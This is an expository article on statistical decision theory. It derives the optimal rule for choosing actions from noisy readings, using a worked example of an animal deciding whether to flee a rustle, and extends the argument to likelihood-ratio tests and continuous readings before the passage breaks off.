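# Choosing actions from noisy sense data to maximise expected value: the optimal decision rule and its derivation

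## What is the problem, and what is needed to state it?

Statistical decision theory studies how an agent should act when the result depends on some fact about the world and the agent has only indirect, unreliable evidence about that fact. For example, a radiologist must decide from a blurred image whether to call a patient back, and a buyer must accept or return a whole shipment after inspecting a few items. Such evidence is noisy, meaning that the same fact can produce different evidence on different occasions, and different facts can produce the same evidence. The aim is to find a rule for choosing actions from evidence that does as well as possible on average.

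Events come in a fixed order:

hidden state → sense reading → action → resulting state → payoff

The hidden state is the fact that matters for the outcome but that the agent cannot observe directly. It produces a sense reading, which is whatever the agent's eyes, ears or instruments deliver. The agent chooses an action using only this reading. The action leads to a resulting state, and the payoff is a number for how good that state is for the agent. The hidden state also affects the result directly, which the line of arrows does not show, so the same action can turn out well in one hidden state and badly in another. If each action had the same result whatever the hidden state, evidence about that state could not improve the choice.

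Abraham Wald gave the first general treatment. By 1938 statisticians had separate theories for estimating unknown quantities and for testing hypotheses, and Freeman (2008), in *Abraham Wald*, credits Wald with being the first to treat both formally as decisions under uncertainty, in a 1939 paper. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, traces the basic ideas to the same paper and mentions as a forerunner Neyman and Pearson's 1933 work on tests that could end in "no choice" as well as in acceptance or rejection. Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, second edition 1972), put personal probability, an individual's own degrees of belief, at the centre of the subject. In later remarks, reposted online in 2016, Savage recalled having hoped only for a better justification of statistics as people then taught and practised it. Meanwhile, engineers and psychologists took up the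 problem as signal detection theory. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, asked how an observer of a varying voltage should decide whether it comes from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. In the same journal issue, Tanner and Swets (1954), in *The human use of information*, applied the theory to human vision and took optimum behaviour to be whatever maximises the expected gain.

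### States, readings and probabilities

An animal feeding in long grass hears a rustle. Either a predator or the wind caused it, and the animal cannot see which. These are the two hidden states, and s stands for the true one. The sense reading, o, is how the rustle sounds, either loud or soft. The prior, P(s), is the probability of each hidden state before any reading. It is 0.1 for predator and 0.9 for wind.

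A set of conditional probabilities connects the reading to the state. P(A|B), the probability of A given B, is the share of B cases in which A also holds, or P(A and B) / P(B). The sensor model, P(o|s), gives the probability of each reading o in each hidden state s. With a predator in the grass, the rustle is loud with probability 0.8 and soft with 0.2. With wind, it is loud with probability 0.2 and soft with 0.8.

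For the animal these numbers point the wrong way. It has the reading and lacks the state, whereas the sensor model starts from the state. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls such probabilities "in a sense, backwards" from the decision-maker's side, and gives the usual name for them when the reading is fixed and the state is in question, which is likelihood. Bayes' theorem turns them round:

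P(s|o) = P(o|s) P(s) / P(o)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each hidden state given the reading. P(o) is the overall probability of the reading, the sum of P(o|s) P(s) over all hidden states.

The theorem is easier to understand with counts. Out of 1,000 rustles, 100 come from predators, and 80 of those are loud. The other 900 come from the wind, and 180 of those are loud. Predators therefore cause 80 of the 260 loud rustles, so P(predator|loud) = 80/260, or about 0.31. The formula gives the same figure, as 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.26. Of the 740 soft rustles, only 20 come from predators, or about 0.03. A loud rustle is four times as probable with a predator as with wind, and hearing one roughly triples the probability that a predator is there. But more than two in three loud rustles still come from the wind, because the wind causes nine times as many rustles as predators do.

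None of this yet tells the animal whether to stay or run. Wind is the better guess about the cause of a loud rustle, but the animal has to choose an action rather than guess the cause. Maloney (2000), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Biological Vision*, likewise describes the theory as fundamentally a theory of preferable actions, in which estimating the state of the world is only one kind of action. Choosing an action requires some account of what the actions lead to.

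### Actions, results and payoffs

The animal has two actions, stay and flee, and its situation can end in one of three ways. It is eaten, with a payoff of −100; it is fed, with a payoff of +10; or it is safe but unfed, with a payoff of 0. Writing s' for the resulting state, u(s') is the payoff and the transition, P(s'|s,a), is the probability that action a taken in hidden state s leads to s'. The transitions for the animal are these:

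| Hidden state | Action | Eaten (−100) | Fed (+10) | Safe but unfed (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | Stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Predator | Flee | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wind | Stay | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wind | Flee | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The animal therefore faces two sources of uncertainty. It does not know whether a predator is there, and even if it did, it could not be sure how staying or fleeing would turn out.

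The standard way to reduce a row of this table to one number is to take its expected value, an average in which each payoff counts in proportion to its probability. Maloney traces the idea to the letters that Pascal and Fermat exchanged in 1654. The name is unfortunate. The course notes *Modelling Rational Agents* point out that the expected throw of a die is 3.5, a number that no die ever shows, and that "expectation" here means nothing more than a probability-weighted average. Applied to the transitions, it gives the state-action value:

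q(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) u(s'), with the sum running over the resulting states s'

For the animal the four values are:

- q(predator, stay) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10 = −45
- q(predator, flee) = 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10
- q(wind, stay) = 1 × 10 = 10
- q(wind, flee) = 1 × 0 = 0

If there is a predator in the grass, fleeing is worth 35 more than staying; if there is only wind, staying is worth 10 more than fleeing. The choice would be easy if the animal could see through the grass. It is difficult only because the animal must choose one action without knowing which case applies.

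Many presentations skip the transition step and make utility depend directly on the hidden state and the action. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) does this, as do Maloney's gain function and Landy's payoff matrix. For an agent that cares only about its average payoff, this is the same problem, with q(s,a) in place of their payoff table. Wald assigns a loss to each wrong decision and minimises the average loss. A loss is a payoff with its sign reversed, so both methods select the same decisions.

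A hidden state must be something the action does not influence, and facts that the action does influence belong among the results. Suppose the hidden states in the animal's problem were "will be eaten" and "will not be eaten". Staying would then look at least as good as fleeing in both, because an animal that will be eaten gets −100 either way, and one that will not be eaten gets 10 for staying and 0 for fleeing. This argument fails because fleeing changes the chance of being eaten. *Modelling Rational Agents* illustrates the same mistake with a student who lists "will pass" and "won't pass" as the states of the world and finds that not studying is better in each. The table above avoids the mistake because fleeing has no effect on whether a predator was there when the grass moved, and its effect on being eaten is in the transitions.

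The resulting states also have to include everything the agent cares about. If running used up energy that the animal needed later, "safe but unfed" would leave that out, and the table would need another result, "safe, unfed and tired", with a lower payoff. In this example, the animal loses only the meal by running.

### Decision functions

A decision function is a table or formula that assigns an action to every possible sense reading. *Decision Problems* (Dimitrakakis, 2014) defines it as a map from the set of possible observations to the set of possible decisions. For example, the table gives an action for a loud rustle and an action for a soft one, although the agent will hear only one of the two on any given occasion. An agent could in principle settle on the whole table before hearing anything. Wald called adopting such a function "inductive behavior", because it fixes what the experimenter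 will do for every possible result.

Write d for a decision function and d(o) for the action that it assigns to reading o. The expected value of d is its average payoff over all hidden states, readings and transitions. Maloney, in the lecture slides *Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes the first part of the averaging as two draws. The prior draws a world, and the likelihood then draws a reading from that world. The decision function supplies the action, and in the animal's case one more draw, from the transitions, settles the result. The probability of any particular course of events is the product along the way. For an animal that flees at loud rustles, the course "predator, loud, flee, safe" has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072. Multiplying each such product by its payoff and adding up gives the expected value, and since q(s,a) already contains the last draw, the sum shortens to

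expected value of d = Σ P(s) P(o|s) q(s, d(o)), with the sum running over all pairs of s and o

With two states and two readings this has four terms.

The formula assumes that the hidden state is the only relevant thing the reading depends on. It also assumes that the result depends on the hidden state and the action, but not on the reading. For example, a loud reading does not itself make a predator more dangerous. The agent's choice of decision function doesn't change the prior or the sensor model, which Simeone states explicitly as the condition that the agent cannot modify the environment. The agent acts only once, and all the probabilities and payoffs are given at the outset. Where they might come from is a separate matter.

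Wald's own statement of the problem includes all of these ingredients except the prior. He lists the possible distributions of the data, the available decisions, the losses and the cost of making observations, and adds that in many statistical problems the existence of a prior "cannot be postulated". Without a prior, a decision function has a separate average value for each hidden state but no overall value. Fleeing at every rustle, for example, is worth −10 if there is a predator and 0 if there is only wind. To combine these two values into one, we have to specify how often each state occurs or how probable it is.

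The animal has exactly four decision functions to choose from:

| Decision function | At a loud rustle | At a soft rustle |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | Stay | Stay |
| Always flee | Flee | Flee |
| Flee when loud | Flee | Stay |
| Flee when soft | Stay | Flee |

"Always stay" and "always flee" ignore the reading, but they are still decision functions. Dimitrakakis notes that the best decision function can therefore never be worse than the best fixed action. "Flee when soft" also fits the definition, and it would suit a place where predators move quietly and the wind is loud. The probabilities and payoffs determine whether it is a good rule. Wald and Maloney also allow randomised decision functions, in which the reading determines only the probabilities of the actions and a chance device picks one. For example, an animal might choose at random between staying and fleeing whenever it hears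 a loud rustle. The four functions in the table are deterministic.

For larger problems, the table is too large to write out. Maloney shows that with n actions and p readings there are n^p deterministic decision functions, because each reading can be paired with any of the n actions. The animal has 2², or four. An agent with ten actions and twenty distinguishable readings, which is still very crude, has 10²⁰, too many to compare one by one.

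## How is the optimal rule derived?

Computing the expected value of one decision function takes little effort, but there are too many functions to check each one. At a billion functions per second, checking 10²⁰ of them would take about three thousand years. Reordering the terms of the expected value makes this search unnecessary.

### The value of one decision function

Write V(d) for the expected value of a decision function d, good or bad. Written out in full, with the resulting states included, it is

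V(d) = Σₛ Σₒ Σₛ' P(s) P(o|s) P(s'|s,d(o)) u(s')

where the subscript on each Σ shows what the sum runs over.

Poole and Mackworth (2017), in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, calculate the same sum, but call a complete course of events a "possible world" and a decision function a "policy" (or part of one, if the agent makes several decisions). In their example, someone hears a forecast of sunny, cloudy or rainy weather, then decides whether to take an umbrella. There are three forecasts and it either rains or doesn't, so the sum for each policy covers six worlds. The first edition of the textbook notes that a possible world has no probability until the agent's decisions have values, which is why the calculation has to start from a particular d.

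For the animal in the long grass, take "flee when loud". Six courses of events can occur:

| Hidden state | Reading | Action | Result | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | Loud | Flee | Eaten | 0.008 | −100 | −0.8 |
| Predator | Loud | Flee | Safe but unfed | 0.072 | 0 | 0 |
| Predator | Soft | Stay | Eaten | 0.010 | −100 | −1.0 |
| Predator | Soft | Stay | Fed | 0.010 | 10 | 0.1 |
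| Wind | Loud | Flee | Safe but unfed | 0.180 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind | Soft | Stay | Fed | 0.720 | 10 | 7.2 |

The contributions add up to 5.5. Almost all the gain comes from the last row, where the wind makes a soft noise and the animal goes on eating.

### Regrouping the sum by reading

In the triple sum, the part that runs over resulting states is the state-action value q(s,d(o)), so

V(d) = Σₛ Σₒ P(s) P(o|s) q(s,d(o))

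A finite sum comes to the same total in any order. Put the readings on the outside:

V(d) = Σₒ [ Σₛ P(s) P(o|s) q(s,d(o)) ]

Each bracket now belongs to one reading, and the only part of the decision function that appears in it is the action assigned to that reading. Define the score of action a at reading o as

W(a,o) = Σₛ P(s) P(o|s) q(s,a)

and the expected value becomes

V(d) = Σₒ W(d(o),o)

So the value of a table is the sum of its rows' scores. If the animal changes its response to soft rustles, only the term for soft rustles changes.

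The terms are grouped by reading, not by hidden state, because the animal can tell readings apart and so can choose an action separately for each one. It cannot do this for each state, because d(loud) and d(soft) both appear in the sum for "predator" and again in the sum for "wind". Fleeing whenever there is a predator and staying whenever there is only wind would give an expected value of 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 10 = 8, but no decision function achieves this, because predators and wind both make loud rustles and the table has only one entry for "loud".

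### Why no other table does better

For each reading o, let b(o) be an action with the highest score at that reading. With finitely many actions there is always at least one. Now compare b with an arbitrary decision function d. At every reading,

W(d(o),o) ≤ W(b(o),o)

because the right-hand side is the largest score available there. Adding up these inequalities over all readings gives

V(d) ≤ V(b)

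Since d was arbitrary, no decision function has a higher expected value than b. That completes the proof.

Conversely, a rule d that assigns a lower-scoring action to some reading that can occur is not optimal. It falls short of b at that reading and cannot make up the difference elsewhere, because at every other reading it can at most equal b. Okasha (2012), in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, proves both directions for an organism that chooses an action after receiving a signal from its environment, with payoffs measured in offspring. A policy has the highest expected payoff if and only if it picks a best action at every signal. Okasha adds that the organism need not calculate anything. A simple habit, such as running away at one signal and staying put otherwise, is optimal if it happens to pick a best action at every signal.

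The proof sets a ceiling, the sum of the highest scores, and then gives a table that reaches it. *Foundations of Multistage Stochastic Programming* (Dommel and Pichler, 2021) treats these two steps separately in its interchangeability principle. The paper minimises costs, but with the signs reversed its inequality gives the ceiling, and it holds for any class of decision functions. Its condition for reaching the ceiling is that the class be "decomposable", which means that if two functions belong to it, so does any function that follows one of them at some readings and the other at the rest. The full set of tables is decomposable because it contains every combination of rows.

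Subtracting the two sums also shows what mistakes cost:

V(b) − V(d) = Σₒ [ W(b(o),o) − W(d(o),o) ]

The loss from a bad table is the sum of the losses in its rows. A row with the right action adds no loss, however the agent arrived at that action. Likewise, an agent that works with approximate probabilities loses nothing if they lead to the right action. Morais and Pillow (2022) illustrate this with a nuclear reactor in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*. An operator has noisy temperature measurements and must shut the reactor down or leave it running, and leaving it running during a meltdown is by far the worst outcome. The exact posterior for the temperature has two peaks, and the smaller one indicates a possible meltdown. Three existing approximation methods miss the smaller peak and lead the operator to leave the reactor on, when shutting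 it down is the better choice. Their own method, which takes the payoffs into account while approximating, looks like a poor fit to the posterior but leads to the right action.

### The four tables ranked

The animal has two actions and two readings, so there are four scores, one for each pair of action and reading. The products P(s) P(o|s) are 0.08 for a predator and a loud rustle, 0.18 for wind and a loud rustle, 0.02 for a predator and a soft rustle, and 0.72 for wind and a soft rustle.

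| Reading | Score of staying | Score of fleeing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 0.08 × (−45) + 0.18 × 10 = −1.8 | 0.08 × (−10) + 0.18 × 0 = −0.8 | Flee |
| Soft | 0.02 × (−45) + 0.72 × 10 = 6.3 | 0.02 × (−10) + 0.72 × 0 = −0.2 | Stay |

The optimal rule is therefore to flee at a loud rustle and stay at a soft one. Picking one score from each row gives the value of every table:

| Decision function | Loud term | Soft term | Expected value |
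|---|---|---|---|
| Flee when loud | −0.8 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Always stay | −1.8 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Always flee | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Flee when soft | −1.8 | −0.2 | −2.0 |

The top line agrees with the 5.5 from the long calculation. Choosing the wrong action in the loud row lowers the expected value by 1.0, and doing so in the soft row lowers it by 6.5. "Flee when soft" makes both mistakes, so its expected value is 7.5 below the best rule's.

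In the earlier count of 1,000 rustles, 80 of the loud ones came from predators and 180 from the wind. Staying at all the loud rustles brings a total of 80 × (−45) + 180 × 10 = −1,800, while fleeing at all of them brings 80 × (−10) = −800. Dividing these totals by 1,000 gives the two scores in the loud row, so each score is what loud rustles contribute to the average payoff over all rustles. Dividing both scores by P(loud) = 0.26 gives the average payoff per loud rustle and leaves the order of the two actions unchanged.

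The animal should flee from a loud rustle even though wind is the more probable cause. Fleeing saves 35 in each of the 80 predator cases, or 2,800 in total, and gives up 10 in each of the 180 wind cases, or 1,800 in total. Both scores in this row are negative, so the animal loses on average whether it stays or flees, but it loses less by fleeing. The benefit of listening is modest, since an animal that always stayed, whatever it heard, would still average 4.5.

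Okasha works through a case with three actions and a different kind of imperfect signal. A foraging animal may face no predator, a snake or a leopard, and it can stay put, climb a tree or flee. Its signal is "safe" when there is no predator and "unsafe" when there is one. The signal is never wrong, but "unsafe" does not distinguish snakes from leopards. The payoffs are Okasha's, and the scores in the last two columns follow from them:

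| Action | No predator (probability 1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) | Score at "safe" | Score at "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Climb | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

The best table is to stay put when the signal is "safe" and climb when it is "unsafe", which is worth 6.33 on average. Okasha compares this with an animal that stays put whatever the signal, which averages 5, and a cautious one that flees when the signal is "unsafe" because fleeing guarantees a payoff of at least 1, which averages 5.67. The six scores are enough to evaluate all nine possible tables. The worst is to climb when the signal is "safe" and stay put when it is "unsafe", which averages 2.5.

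### How much work the rule saves

With |A| actions and |O| readings, there are |A| to the power |O| decision functions but only |A| × |O| scores. For the animal, both numbers are four, so using scores doesn't reduce the number of calculations. The agent with ten actions and twenty readings has 10²⁰ possible decision functions but needs only 200 scores. For each of the twenty readings, it picks the action with the highest of ten scores.

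Poole and Mackworth use counts like these to show that listing policies is a very inefficient way to find the best one. The umbrella problem has 2³ = 8 policies. In their fire alarm example, an agent decides whether to check for smoke and then whether to call for help. Three yes-or-no facts are available for the second decision, so it has eight possible readings and 2⁸ = 256 decision functions. Combined with the four ways of deciding when to check, these give 1,024 policies. In general, n yes-or-no facts give 2ⁿ readings, and a yes-or-no decision then has 2 to the power 2ⁿ decision functions. With five facts, there are more than four billion decision functions but only 64 scores, one for each of the two actions under each of the 32 readings.

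The number of readings still doubles with each additional fact, but an agent that has already received its reading can skip all the other rows. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, distinguish two ways of analysing a decision. In the "normal form", the decision maker compares complete strategies, each with an action for every possible result. In the "extensive form", they take the results one at a time and find the best action for each. Raiffa and Schlaifer prove that the two forms lead to the same choices. They prefer the extensive form, partly because someone who already has the result need not work out what to do about results that did not occur.

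Their own example shows the agreement numerically. A manufacturer can adjust a component by hand before installing it in an electronic system, or leave it alone. An expensive and fallible test is available. If we take the test results one at a time, the best action after a favourable result is to leave the component alone, which is worth 85, and the best action after an unfavourable result is to adjust it, which is worth 65. The two results have probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, so testing is worth 76 on average. Comparing complete strategies also gives 76 for this rule, and only 57 for the rule with the actions swapped. However, adjusting the component without any test is worth 82, because the test costs more than its information is worth. Choosing the best action for each reading makes the best use of a reading, but whether to pay for the reading is a separate decision. The animal does not face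 that decision, because it hears the rustles anyway.

### Ties, impossible readings and coin tosses

Two actions sometimes share the highest score. If predators caused one rustle in fifteen instead of one in ten, staying and fleeing at a loud rustle would both score about −0.53, so "always stay" and "flee when loud" would be equally good. The proof still holds, because it requires only that b(o) be one of the highest-scoring actions. The optimal table is then no longer unique, which is why Okasha speaks of a class of optimal policies. How the agent breaks a tie doesn't affect its expected value.

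Some readings may have probability zero. For example, the animal's ears might also be able to register a roar, which neither the wind nor any predator in that place ever produces. Every product P(s) P(roar|s) is then zero, so every action scores zero at a roar and the table may list any action for it. Okasha excludes this case by assuming that every signal has positive probability. That version of the proof needs the assumption because it averages over the states given the signal, and the average is undefined for a signal with probability zero. Scores are defined for every reading, so a proof that uses them doesn't need the assumption. If the animal did hear a roar, its sensor model would be wrong, which is a more serious problem that the rule does not address.

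Randomised decision functions cannot beat the best deterministic one. Let the animal flee from loud rustles with probability p and otherwise stay. The loud term is then

(1 − p) × (−1.8) + p × (−0.8) = −1.8 + p

which is highest at p = 1, where the animal always flees. The same holds at any reading and for any number of actions, because a weighted average of several scores cannot exceed the largest of them. Simeone gives this argument in general form: the average payoff is linear in the probabilities of the actions, so a deterministic choice is always among the best. Nor does it help to draw a whole table at random, since the result is an average of the tables' values.

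When actions have equal expected value, choosing between them by coin toss does no harm. Icard, in *Why Be Random?*, imagines a driver approaching a stop sign at an empty intersection. Driving through would save time but might bring a fine if a patrol officer is watching. On the view associated with Savage, the driver may toss a coin only if the two options look equally attractive. Randomising matters more when there is no prior. A decision rule is still clearly inferior if another does at least as well in every hidden state and better in at least one. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, shows that a random mixture of rules can be better in this sense than a rule that no single deterministic rule beats.

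### The rule as minimum expected loss

Statisticians usually follow Wald and minimise expected loss. A Bayes rule is a decision rule with the smallest expected loss under a given prior. By Rougier's Bayes Rule Theorem, a Bayes rule exists if the set of actions is finite, and choosing the action with the smallest expected loss given each observation produces one. The proof is the one above with the inequality reversed. Rougier calls the result "astounding" because it "converts an apparently intractable problem into a simple one".

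An infinite set of actions may have no best action. For example, if an agent could name any positive whole number n and receive 1 − 1/n, a larger number would always give more. University of Bath lecture notes, also titled *Statistical Decision Theory*, state that a Bayes rule may not be unique and in "weird cases" may not exist. But an infinite set often does have a best action. If the action is an estimate of an unknown quantity and the loss is the squared error, the best estimate is the mean of the posterior. The Bath notes also consider a loss proportional to the error, with different rates for guessing too low and too high. If the rate for guessing too low is three times the rate for guessing too high, the best estimate is the 75th percentile of the posterior.

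Changing the sign of every payoff is one way of getting losses. Raiffa and Schlaifer use another, called opportunity loss or regret, which measures how far an action falls short of the best action for the true state. If there is a predator, the animal loses 35 by staying and nothing by fleeing. If there is only wind, it loses 10 by fleeing and nothing by staying. The expected losses are:

| Reading | Loss from staying | Loss from fleeing |
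|---|---|---|
| Loud | 0.08 × 35 = 2.8 | 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 |
| Soft | 0.02 × 35 = 0.7 | 0.72 × 10 = 7.2 |

Fleeing when the sound is loud and staying when it is soft again give the smallest losses, which add up to 2.5. This is the difference between the 8 that the animal would average if it could see through the grass and the 5.5 it expects under this rule. For any decision function, the expected opportunity loss is 8 minus the expected value. The 8 depends only on the prior and the state-action values, so it is the same for all four decision functions, and minimising expected loss selects the same one as maximising expected value.

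### What the proof takes for granted

One restriction from the animal's problem turns out to be unnecessary. There the payoff depends on the hidden state and the action, but not on the reading. Raiffa and Schlaifer let it depend on the reading as well, for example when an inspection destroys the good items in a sample. The term for each reading still contains only the action chosen at that reading, so the argument goes through as before. It does need the following four premises:

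1. **The action at each reading is free.** Any action may go with any reading, whatever the table contains in its other rows. Otherwise the table made up of the highest-scoring actions might not be available, as when an animal has the strength to flee from only some of the rustles it hears.
2. **The action at one reading does not affect any other reading's term.** Without this premise the sum would not split into separate scores. It would not split, for instance, if two animals heard different rustles and the payoff depended on what both of them did.
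3. **The frequencies of the readings do not depend on the table.** The same P(s) and P(o|s) appear in the value of every decision function. Raiffa and Schlaifer express this by treating chance as a second player, whose moves the decision maker cannot control. Predators that learned which rustles make the animal run would violate it.
4. **The aim is an average.** Adding up the rows is legitimate because the expected value is a probability-weighted sum. An agent that wanted the best possible worst case, or a high chance of reaching some fixed total, would be maximising something that need not separate into one term per reading.

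## What changes when the sense reading is continuous?

So far the animal has heard only "loud" or "soft". But loudness varies along a scale, as do most things that instruments measure. Here x is a reading that can take any value in a range. The optimal rule hardly changes, because the agent still picks the action with the highest score for the reading it gets. But there are now infinitely many possible readings, and each one has probability zero, so the sensor model needs a new form and the proof needs some extra conditions.

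### Densities instead of probabilities

Let x be the loudness of a rustle, on a scale where 0 is typical for wind and negative values are softer. The probability that a rustle has a loudness of exactly 1.5 is zero. Only ranges of loudness have positive probabilities, which we find using a density, p(x|s). The probability that x falls between two values, given s, is the area under the density curve between them. For a narrow interval of width h around x, this area is approximately p(x|s) × h.

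The density is a probability per unit of x, so it can be greater than 1. A normal distribution (the bell curve) has a peak density of about 0.4 when its standard deviation is 1, and about 4 when its standard deviation is 0.1. The total area under the curve is 1 in both cases.

The size of a density also depends on the unit. If the sensor reports loudness in tenths of the old unit, the readings spread over a range ten times as wide and every density falls to a tenth of its old value. The score of every action falls to a tenth too, so the best action stays the same. On a nonlinear scale, such as a logarithmic one, the factor varies with the reading. But at any given reading it is the same for every hidden state and every action, so the ranking of the actions still doesn't change.

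With densities in place of P(o|s) and an integral in place of the sum over readings, the score and the expected value are

W(a,x) = Σₛ P(s) p(x|s) q(s,a)

V(d) = ∫ W(d(x),x) dx

Changing the unit leaves V(d) alone, because the scores shrink by the same factor as the range of readings grows.

The statisticians' version of the rule, which Wang and Dobriban (2026) call classical in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, minimises expected loss given that the reading X equals x. When the reading is continuous, that event has probability zero, so the elementary formula for a conditional probability gives 0/0. Dommel and Pichler raise this objection to the usual way of writing problems with several decisions in a row, which conditions on exact past observations. Probability theory has ways of defining such conditional averages, but the score can be defined without them. V(d) is an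 average over all readings, and W(a,x) is the quantity being integrated, so the agent never divides by the probability of x.

### The likelihood-ratio test

With two hidden states and two actions, the comparison of scores takes a simple form. The animal should flee at x if W(flee,x) > W(stay,x). Written out, this is

P(predator) p(x|predator) q(predator,flee) + P(wind) p(x|wind) q(wind,flee) > P(predator) p(x|predator) q(predator,stay) + P(wind) p(x|wind) q(wind,stay)

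Collect the predator terms on the left and the wind terms on the right:

P(predator) p(x|predator) × [q(predator,flee) − q(predator,stay)] > P(wind) p(x|wind) × [q(wind,stay) − q(wind,flee)]

The first bracket is what fleeing saves if there is a predator, which is 35. The second is what fleeing gives up if there is only wind, which is 10. Both are positive, so we can divide without reversing the inequality:

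p(x|predator) / p(x|wind) > (0.9 × 10) / (0.1 × 35) = 18/7 ≈ 2.57

The left-hand side, called the likelihood ratio, depends only on the sensor, and the threshold on the right depends only on the prior and the state-action values. If a meal becomes more valuable or predators become rarer, the threshold moves, but the animal doesn't have to relearn what rustles sound like. Changing the unit of loudness multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

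The same test works when the ears give only two readings, as in the earlier example. A loud rustle had a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which is above the threshold of 2.57, and a soft one had a ratio of 0.25, which is below it. The test also works for a reading made up of many numbers, such as a full recording of the sound. With two hidden states, the agent needs only the ratio from the recording, however long it is.

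If one action were better in both hidden states, one of the brackets would be zero or negative. The agent could then take that action whatever it heard, without needing a test.

### One cut point

Suppose loudness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both hidden states, with mean 0 for wind and mean 2 for a predator. The densities are

p(x|wind) = e^(−x²/2) / √(2π)

p(x|predator) = e^(−(x−2)²/2) / √(2π)

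and their ratio is e^(2x−2). It exceeds 18/7 when 2x − 2 > ln(18/7), so the animal should flee when

x > 1 + ½ ln(18/7) ≈ 1.47

This value is a cut point, a reading at which the best action changes. A rustle of loudness 1 is midway between the two means and has the same probability density whether the source is a predator or wind. Between 1 and 1.47, the sound fits a predator better than it fits wind, but the animal should still stay because wind is much more common.

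To find the expected value, we need only the areas on either side of the cut point. A predator's rustle is above 1.47 with probability 0.70, and a wind rustle with probability 0.07. The animal therefore stays with a predator there in 30% of predator cases, at a loss of 35 each time, and flees from mere wind in 7% of wind cases, at a loss of 10. Perfect knowledge of the hidden state would be worth 8, so the rule is worth 8 − 0.1 × 0.299 × 35 − 0.9 × 0.070 × 10, or about 6.32. Other cut points do worse:

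| Flee above | Share of predator rustles that trigger flight | Share of wind rustles that trigger flight | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 3.42 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 6.02 |
| 1.47 | 70% | 7% | 6.32 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 6.05 |
| Never flee | 0% | 0% | 4.50 |

A small error in the cut point lowers the expected value only slightly, because the two scores are equal at 1.47 and nearly equal close by. An error of 0.1 lowers it by about 0.01, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the error.

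For a noisier sensor with the same means and a standard deviation of σ in both states, the cut point is 1 + (σ²/2) ln(18/7). It rises with σ, so an animal with worse hearing needs to hear a louder sound to justify giving up a meal. At σ = 3 the cut point is 5.25, far above the average loudness of a predator, and only about one in seven predator rustles is that loud.

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox describe an observer of a varying voltage who faces a problem of this kind. Psychologists use similar models for perception. For example, *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) models people judging which of two patterns has the stronger contrast.

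### Two cut points

An optimal rule need not have the form "flee above some level". Suppose that predators are no louder than the wind on average but vary more, because some of them creep and others crash through the grass. Both means are then 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for wind and 2 for predators. The ratio is

p(x|predator) / p(x|wind) = ½ e^(3x²/8)

which exceeds 18/7 when x² > (8/3) ln(36/7), or |x| > 2.09. The animal should flee from very loud rustles and from very soft ones, and stay for everything in between. This rule is worth about 5.21. If the animal could only flee above a single level, the best level would still be 2.09, but the expected value would be 4.85. That is half of the possible improvement on the 4.5 it gets by always staying.

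The cut points are the readings at which the ratio crosses the threshold, so their number depends on how the ratio varies with x. If the ratio rises steadily with x, as in the first example, there is at most one cut point. In the second example, the ratio has its minimum, ½, at x = 0. If predators caused more than about 36% of rustles, the threshold would fall below ½, so there would be no cut points and the animal should flee at every loudness.

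### What the proof needs beyond the finite case

The proof carries over with an integral in place of the sum. If b(x) is an action with the highest score at each reading x, no decision function has a higher expected value than b. This requires that a best action exist at each reading and that b have a well-defined expected value. Both conditions always hold when there are finitely many readings and actions.

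The first requirement always holds when the number of actions is finite, as it is with two. It can fail when the agent chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to run. Wang and Dobriban use a standard sufficient condition in their own problem. Stated for payoffs instead of losses, the condition is that the set of actions is compact and the score is upper semicontinuous. On a line, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points. Upper semicontinuity means that when a sequence of actions approaches a limit, the score at the limit is at least as high as the level the scores approach.

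The second requirement is called measurability. An expected value is an integral, and to integrate we need a definite probability for sets such as "all readings at which the animal flees". Intervals have one, and so do all the other Borel sets, which are the sets that can be built from intervals in countably many steps by joining sets together and taking complements. They include every set of readings likely to come up in practice. But some sets of real numbers are so irregular that they have no length consistent with the lengths of intervals. Suppose staying and fleeing were equally good over a whole range of loudness, and within that range the animal fled at the readings in such a set. Its chance of being eaten would be undefined, even though it chose a best action at every reading.

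A decision function is Borel measurable if, for every Borel set of actions, the readings that lead to an action in that set also form a Borel set. A measurable selection is a measurable function that picks one best action at every reading. When there are finitely many actions, we can construct one by listing the actions in a fixed order and always taking the first of the best ones. *The Algorithmic Geometry of Decompression Schedules* (2025) proves this for the choice of a breathing gas at each moment of a dive. The moments at which the first gas is best form a measurable set, as do the moments at which the second is best and the first is not, and so on down the list. The animal could, for example, settle ties in favour of staying.

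A similar method works when an action consists of several numbers, such as a direction and a distance. It takes the best actions with the smallest first number, then those among them with the smallest second number, and so on until one action is left. *A measurable equivariant Weierstrass theorem* (2026) shows that, for compact sets, the chosen point is a Borel measurable function of the set. If the set of best actions also varies measurably with the reading, the whole rule is measurable.

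The general result comes from Brown and Purves (1973), in *Measurable Selections of Extrema*, who had the search for optimal statistical procedures in mind. Van Zyl (2023) restates their theorem in *A minimax approach to duality for linear distributional sensitivity testing*. It concerns minima, and for maxima its conditions are these:

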